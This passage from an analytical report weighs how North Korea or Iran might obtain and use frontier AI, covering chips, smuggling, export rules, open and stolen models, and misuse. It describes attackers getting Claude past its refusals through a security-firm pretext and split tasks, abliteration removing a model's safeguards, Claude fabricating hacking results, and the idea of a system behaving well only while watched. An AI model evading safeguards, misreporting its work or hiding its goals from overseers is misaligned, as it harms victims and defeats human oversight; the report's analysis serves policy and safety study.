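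Their current data centres are far too small. North Korea has no known large ones. Before the war, Iran's national platform was equivalent to perhaps 300 H100s at best and would have needed more than 130 years for the run. Even after the expansion to 400 petaflops that Iran planned for 2026, it would have needed about a century if officials were counting at 16-bit precision, or a little over three years at 64-bit.

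Expertise is harder to estimate. A cluster of this size breaks down many times during a run, and engineers have to find the faulty parts and restart from a saved copy of the model. They also need compute to test their methods before the run. For Olmo 3, a much smaller open model, the final run took only 18 percent of the chip time spent on training-related work and experiments took the rest, according to *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*. At that ratio, a programme to build a model like Grok 4 would need more than five times the compute of the final run. A country that copies published methods can skip some of these experiments, so the real multiple might be lower.

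A few hundred capable engineers might be enough to train a frontier model, and either government could probably assemble such a team over several years, even though Iran has lost engineers to emigration. Learning to run large clusters without one to practise on would be much harder.

### Buying and smuggling chips

Neither state can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and it depends on three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The world's five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and 146,000 is less than 1 percent of that, so the difficulty is finding someone willing to sell them.

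The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. Sellers need a licence to send these chips to the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which includes Iran and North Korea (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The H100 exceeds the performance threshold for these controls almost tenfold. Older sanctions forbid nearly all American trade with both countries, so sellers are unlikely to get a licence for either. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including TSMC's.

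China makes its own AI chips and could supply some. But the Institute for Progress expected Chinese production in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 percent of American production, and Huawei's chips run on software that often malfunctions in large clusters. Chinese developers already cannot get enough chips, so Beijing would have to divert them from its own companies. Recorded Future expects Iran to seek help with AI from China and Russia. They could more easily provide training and software than tens of thousands of scarce chips.

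China has smuggled in chips on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch got about 530,000 by adding up alleged diversions and allowing for undetected ones, and about 700,000 from the number of dealers in China and the volumes they sell. The first figure depends heavily on Epoch's guess that about a quarter of diversions come to light. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

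Trade records suggest that smuggling is extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American research group C4ADS (2026), which studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions were among the likely direct buyers of restricted Nvidia chips.

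American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. Epoch estimates that the diverted servers held the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s, nearly enough for a training run like Grok 4's. The case has not been proven in court, and the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

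North Korea or Iran would find it much harder than China to smuggle in chips. The smugglers supplying China can hide their shipments in an enormous legal trade in electronics, and reselling the chips inside China is not illegal. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Chinese buyers also have data centres to put the chips in. Even so, a $120 million order by a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff.

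Either state might find it simplest to buy from Chinese dealers. Dealers have told reporters about orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000. North Korea or Iran would need more than 70 orders of 2,000 to assemble the full cluster, and Beijing would probably notice so many scarce chips leaving the country.

Iran's known grey-market purchases are tiny by comparison. On North Korea, Hyuk Kim's survey for 38 North says only that sanctions may have frustrated attempts to buy hardware.

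### Front companies and rented computing

A front company in a third country can hide who is buying. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that its licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An Iranian company therefore can't get around the rule by opening an office in Dubai. The guidance is less effective against a company whose owners conceal their connection to Iran or North Korea, and North Korea has extensive experience using false identities.

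Renting chips would be cheaper than buying them, and the renter would not have to import them or supply the power. Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, at about $2 per H100-hour. The 146,000-chip run would cost about $700 million, roughly a third of what North Korean hackers stole in 2025.

Until November 2026, American export rules largely left this route open. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sanctions stopped American cloud companies from serving Iran or North Korea, but a foreign data centre could rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company barred from buying them. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly used about 2,300 such chips in Indonesia under a deal worth up to $100 million, according to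 Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. They were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so the cluster could almost have completed a GPT-4-scale training run in 100 days.

BIS (2026) announced a rule against such arrangements on 15 November, effective four days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the precision of those operations in bits. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

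The rule counts linked data centres together and covers access through intermediaries. It also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A licence is also needed when someone else uses rented chips to train a model for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve that red flag before selling to it. Data centres already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

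At the limit of 750 H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 53 years. To finish in 100 days, a customer would have to rent that many at each of about 195 unconnected data centres, and the chips could not work together efficiently.

The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it had this authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's powers.

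Enforcement is difficult because a data centre's operator may sincerely believe that its customer is a software company in Singapore. The United States also has little control over smuggled chips in China, though it has tried to gain more control over chips sold there legally. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau now considers sales of the H200, an upgraded H100, to China case by case. The rule in the Federal Register requires the Chinese recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

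Hyuk Kim names cloud computing as a sanctions risk but gives no example of North Korea renting chips. A hi-tech.ua article is headlined *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*, but it reports only that North Korea could lease capacity.

### Falling compute needs

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as researchers improve training methods and data. Estimates of the rate range from about threefold to sixfold a year. A 50-fold fall would take about 3.6 years at threefold and 2.2 years at sixfold. Counting from Grok 4's release, a 100-day run on about 2,900 H100s could match Grok 4's ability sometime between autumn 2027 and early 2029.

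For both states, the chips would then cost about $88 million at the normal price and draw 5 MW at peak. Iran could pay for them with one year's AI budget, or with three years' budgets at grey-market prices. Two orders of the largest size that dealers described would supply enough chips. A renter using 750 H100s, the most the remote-access rule allows without a licence, could finish the training run in 13 months instead of 53 years. BIS will have to lower that limit over time if it wants the limit to keep preventing the training of models of that ability.

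But these rates are very uncertain. Researchers estimate them by comparing models' test scores with their training compute, and for closed models the compute figure is often itself a guess. The rate also varies with the ability they measure. Epoch finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which is a different quantity, has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of the savings in training come from distillation, and some methods may help large runs more than small ones. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret. If an isolated state benefited from only a twofold fall each year, it would have to wait 5.6 years.

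The frontier will also have moved by then. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about 33 times Grok 4's after 2.2 years and about 300 times after 3.6 years. The larger run would need about 45 million H100s for 100 days, so growth may well slow before then. Even with slower growth, a state that reached Grok 4's level in 2028 would be years behind. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030. Long before North Korea or Iran could train such a model, either would probably find it easier to obtain a finished one.

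Falling compute needs therefore matter most for the worry that a weak state will develop dangerous AI without ever leading the field. The design of a slowdown could affect how soon this happens. Limits on research at the leading laboratories would probably slow the efficiency improvements that a small programme depends on. A limit only on the size of training runs might speed up those improvements, because the leading laboratories would have a stronger reason to get more out of less compute.

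## Open, stolen and shared models as routes to advanced AI

A government that cannot train a frontier model may still get hold of one. It can download an open-weight model, steal the weights of a closed one, distil a stronger model, or ask an ally for help. Downloading is by far the easiest. Iran's national platform already offers downloaded models, and the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky seems to run one offline.

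### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability instead. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to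 do. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and they have no defenders.

Later measurements disagree on whether the gap is still closing. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of cyber ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a much smaller gap in general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier.

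All these figures compare public releases. Laboratories may have had better models in private, as Raschka points out, so open models could be further behind the best that exists. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which makes a trailing model look closer to the leaders than it is. Four to seven months is still a reasonable rough estimate of how long a state would wait for a free model as good as today's best, provided somebody keeps publishing such models.

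### The hardware for one copy and for a million agents

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, or weights, and uses 40 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.3 is built on the same base model, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes, so it should need about the same hardware.

If each weight takes up one byte, the model fills 753 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need ten chips. Servers usually come with eight, so the practical minimum is two servers, with 16 chips in total. Together they hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 527 for the text the model is processing. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $480,000, or $1.4 million at three times the price, which Iranian buyers have paid. They would draw about 27 kilowatts at peak. An operator who stored each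 weight in half a byte could use one server, but the model's output would be somewhat worse.

Running GLM-5.3 at a workable level takes 16 chips, about one nine-thousandth of the cluster needed to train a model like Grok 4. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says this would take an enormous amount of computing power. That is true for someone at home, but either North Korea or Iran could afford the chips.

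Running many agents is much more expensive. One set of 16 chips can serve several agents at once, because the chips can read each weight from memory once and use it for all of them. But each agent also needs memory for its own text. If, as an illustration, a long task takes up 10 gigabytes per agent, one set can serve about 50 agents. Ten thousand agents would then need 3,200 chips costing $96 million, and a million would need 320,000 chips, more than twice as many as the training run.

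Aschenbrenner's scenario of a North Korea with millions of stolen superintelligences therefore requires a vast number of chips as well as the weights. Even if more efficient software cut the requirement tenfold, a million agents would still need 32,000 chips. Before the war, Iran's national platform could have run about 900 agents on the most generous reading of its capacity, and could barely have loaded one copy on the least generous. So the controls that prevent these states from training a frontier model also limit what they can do with a finished one. A few dozen agents may be enough for a hacking group, but replacing a country's missing scientists would take far more.

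### Stealing the weights

The weights of a model this size fit on a portable drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit connection would take about 100 minutes. Anthropic has said it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, the same transfer would take almost nine days, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, provides the usual yardstick for this kind of protection. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

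| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit on the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
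| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

North Korea probably belongs at the fourth level, since its hackers have stolen billions from companies that had strong reasons to protect their money. Its IT workers, some of whom apply for jobs in AI, are also the kind of insider the third level is meant to stop. The Iranian groups described in public reports look less capable, although Iran's government could assign more people to a target it valued highly.

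RAND judged in 2024 that its fifth security level was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic repeated that judgement in February 2026, when it announced a new version of its safety policy. It had not claimed that the security standard it adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 would stop states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind ties its recommended protections to RAND's levels, but says their value depends on other developers adopting similar ones. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how well the protections work, and the laboratories have good reasons not to publish the details.

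No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, but there have been smaller incidents. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared with approved researchers. The same year a hacker read internal discussions at OpenAI but, according to The New York Times, did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. The lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never find out.

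Stolen weights also lose their value quickly. If open models catch up in four to seven months, theft saves a state roughly that much time. This could matter a lot in a crisis, but for most purposes a patient government can wait for an open model and avoid the risk of stealing one. Theft would become more valuable if developers stopped publishing strong models, so an agreement that restricted open weights would also have to require better security at the laboratories.

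### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking in, by asking it questions and training another model on its answers. This can be cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an open Alibaba model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics.

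In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax allegedly accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. The allegations are plausible, but the number of exchanges does not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

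A copy also lacks much of what made the original strong. Whoever makes it still needs their own base model and chips, and the copy learns only from the answers the original gives. An evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may illustrate this. They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI gives Kimi K3 a score of 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. Its headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, the reason is probably that American models refuse most requests to write such attacks, so there are few answers to copy.

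GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can make up for this. Z.ai says the model gained its hacking ability through further training on longer and more varied practice tasks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. That training required engineers and compute that North Korea and Iran mostly lack. The two states could use distillation to adapt an open model to a narrow job, but distillation would not give them a frontier model.

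### Help from Russia and China

Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty in June 2024. Article 10 commits them to exchanges and joint research in science and technology, including AI, space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy and information technology. It doesn't commit either country to providing models, chips or money. North Korea has since said it is sending students and researchers to Russia, which fits Article 10 but is a modest form of help.

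Russian military help is better documented. A monitoring team set up by 11 governments reported in May 2025 that Russia had sent North Korea air defence systems and jamming equipment, and had passed on data from North Korean missiles used in Ukraine that improved their guidance. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said the following month that Russia had agreed to help North Korea start making Iranian-designed attack drones, though this claim came from a party to the war. Combat data could help train the systems that Khang Vu writes about, but no public evidence shows that Russia has supplied a large AI model or the chips to run one. Russia has no frontier model of its own, and it is also under export controls.

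The proven transfer between Iran and Russia went mainly to Russia. Iran supplied attack drones from 2022 and helped Russia build a factory for them in Tatarstan. In 2025, Ukrainian specialists found an Nvidia computer in one such drone, but the find does not show which country added it or whether Russia has shared such improvements with Iran. The factory shows that these governments will share weapons technology when both benefit, so they could also share AI.

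China has much more to offer. Its researchers often write AI papers with North Koreans despite the UN restrictions. This work teaches skills, but it is not evidence that anyone handed over a model. There is no public record of China giving North Korea or Iran the weights of a closed model. It has little need to, since Chinese companies publish models close to their best for anyone to use.

### Holding models back

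Developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by limiting who gets it first, which is known as staged release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

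SC Media's July article *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months. In the article, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that GLM-5.2 was good at detecting flaws but that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at turning them into attacks. GLM-5.3 appeared the following month. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

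Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and it has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous. But the figures also show Anthropic's own lead shrinking, and CAISI published a similar assessment. The delay was slightly under five months for this one skill. It is probably longer over a wider range of cyber tasks, since Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for the newer Mythos 5.

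Z.ai also tried a staged release, but it held back the weights for only two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for the requirement. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer enforce its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. One of these techniques, abliteration, identifies the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. The altered model refused only 6 percent of harmful requests and could still do most ordinary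 work.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after saying it was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved users can use its full abilities. If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, they will match those abilities between January and April 2027. This range is uncertain because each new jump may be harder to copy than the last. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos, although GLM-5.3 soon came close on at least one test.

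A November test of another restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, suggests that the wait could be short. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's. There the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

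The value of a few months depends on what defenders do with them. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A study quoted by Mediafax compared 13 members with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access, and found that the 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws. The gain was only about 40 percent when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic picked the members, so they may have differed from other companies to begin with.

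Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Holding back a model therefore helps most when software makers can deliver fixes quickly.

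### The case for publishing weights

Open models greatly benefit people with no hostile purpose. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study a model's internals, which AISI says some of its safety work requires. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. In a sanctioned country, open models may be the only ones that ordinary programmers and students can lawfully use.

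Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in the summer of 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself because it could not get access to a capable enough closed model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use a model in the middle of an attack, and most victims of North Korean hackers do not have such engineers.

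The argument became more pressing in October 2026, when a wave of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) asked whether he had misjudged the danger, but thought the rush of people and money into fixing the flaws seemed to show that the system was working.

If companies stopped publishing open models, North Korea and Iran would still have the ones they have already downloaded. Stopping could keep stronger models from them, but only if Chinese companies took part. The best American open model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's measure was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only American companies stopped publishing, North Korea could still download the better Chinese models.

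## What a government could do with a powerful system, and whether it could control it

A hostile government that gets hold of a capable model still has to do serious harm with it and keep it working towards the government's goals. There is good evidence that governments can do this in hacking, much less evidence that they can do it with biological weapons, and only arguments about whether they could do it with superintelligence.

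### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of a state directing a frontier model involves China. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful.

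The hackers had built a program that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, which took one to four hours in Anthropic's example. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings before approving the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the data by its value to spies. A person then decided what to take.

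Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for a legitimate security company testing its defences, and each small job looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of the requests, which reached several a second. But the estimate doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions. People chose whom to attack and what to steal, so they were directing the model even if they did little of the work.

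However, the hackers had to check all of Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several experts doubted the 90 percent figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the case looked more like advanced automation under human direction, and that existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the autonomy was probably overstated, but found other details convincing, such as the invented results and the low success rate. He still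 thought off-the-shelf AI tools had made spying easier.

Others complained that outsiders could not check the report. It contained none of the internet addresses or file fingerprints that security companies usually publish to help others look for the same attackers, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. He had an interest too, because Meta published open models.

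The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Claude may have been better at the job in 2025, but using it meant that Anthropic could watch the operation and close the accounts.

### Attacks with less human involvement

Hackers have since used AI for more of their work. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google says it may have prevented this (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*).

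In November Google described exploit_agent, a program it had found on an exposed server. The program compares popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process without a person involved (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Comments in the program's settings were in Russian, but this does not show that a government was behind it. Google also found a group linked to China building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

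Attackers used 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may explain some of the increase, but we can't tell how much from the count alone. AI also produces a lot of attack code that fails. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online.

A state short of chips can also steal the computing it needs. In some break-ins in 2026, attackers ran AI models on their victims' cloud accounts and ran up charges of as much as $1 million before anyone stopped them. Help Net Security reports that criminals resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. North Korea's hackers could easily steal or buy it, but victims notice such large charges and cut off the access.

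### Biological weapons

Much less is publicly known about how AI might help a state make biological weapons, partly because a realistic experiment would be dangerous and a government would keep the results secret. Judging by past attempts, practical skill is a large part of the difficulty. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

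As Aschenbrenner fears, a model could give North Korea's few top scientists some of the expertise they lack. But they would still have to do the laboratory work, and they could not easily use an AI system to check whether they had done it properly.

Even if a government could control the AI, it might not be able to control a biological weapon, since a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. North Korea's health system is weak, so its rulers have a strong reason not to use such a weapon except in desperation. They might still want one as a deterrent, and a laboratory accident could then cause an epidemic.

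### Repression at home

Repression needs the least capable AI and may be the easiest use for a government to control. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in 1989 to watch 16 million people. A language model can do part of that work by reading what people write.

A government would need few chips to have a model read everything its population writes. A model like GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, which takes around 80 billion operations. At the useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one H100 could process about 5,000 tokens a second, or 430 million a day. If each of Iran's roughly 90 million people wrote 1,000 tokens a day, about 210 chips could process all of it. They would cost $6.3 million at the normal price. North Korea, with about 26 million people, would need around 60 chips.

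A smaller model would need even fewer chips. Getting the messages is harder because encrypted apps hide them, but a government can block those apps and push people towards ones it controls.

Mistakes matter less to such a government than to most users of AI. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of Iranians as disloyal, it would produce 900,000 false suspects. That is far too many to investigate fairly, but a police force that mainly wants to frighten people might accept it.

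Governments can also buy tools for shaping opinion. Google found a contractor building a system to run more than 100,000 fake social media accounts. The contractor planned to sell the system to its own government and to foreign customers. New accounts would imitate ordinary browsing before spreading political messages. Another system that Google investigated prompted its models to copy local slang and add deliberate typing errors.

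### The nuclear balance

The largest danger would be an AI system that let one country destroy another's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed this with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. They see three ways in which AI might take that ability away:

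- helping an attacker find and destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once
- cutting the enemy's leaders off from their forces
- improving missile defence enough to stop whatever survives

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably hold, unless AI advances too quickly for other countries to adapt.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine sonar with magnetic readings and radar images of submarines' wakes, but radar barely works through seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. AI looks more promising for finding missile launchers that move by road, because governments already collect more satellite images than analysts can study. But the defender can respond cheaply by putting nets over roads and building decoys.

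Missile defence has to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes of launch, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

An attacker would need all of this to work on the first attempt, without a full test. Winter-Levy doubts that a leader would trust an AI system to have found every target and fire hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. But he and Lalwani take seriously the possibility of a very fast advance in AI. Rivals can see a country building missile defences and respond, but they might not notice that its software had suddenly become much better at analysing satellite images.

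Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He argues that cost has been the main obstacle to a disarming attack, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s by doing most of the engineering and paperwork. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll of such an attack from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order it.

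His figures do not fully support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two equally expensive. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall two- or threefold, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, since much of the price of a specialised part covers its design and testing. He may be right, but projects this large would also give rivals years of warning.

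Even a failed attempt to gain this advantage could be dangerous. A government that fears losing its missiles may move them around more and let junior officers launch them, which makes accidents more likely. North Korea's plans for AI in its armed forces raise the same concern.

North Korea and Iran could not disarm the United States, whatever software they obtain, because they lack the satellites, submarines and precise missiles needed to do it. North Korea is more likely to be disarmed itself. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

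Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but little ability to force it to give up anything it cares about. If deterrence survives, the United States or China could likewise protect its most important interests after falling behind in AI, and Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive becomes much harder to defend.

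### Two views of control

All of these uses depend on the AI doing roughly what the government wants. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not do so, whoever built it. If Anyone Builds It says that no one is remotely close to being able to harness such a system. Developers do not write a model's goals into it directly, and they understand little of what happens inside it. A system that behaves well while people can check it might therefore pursue other goals once they can't stop it.

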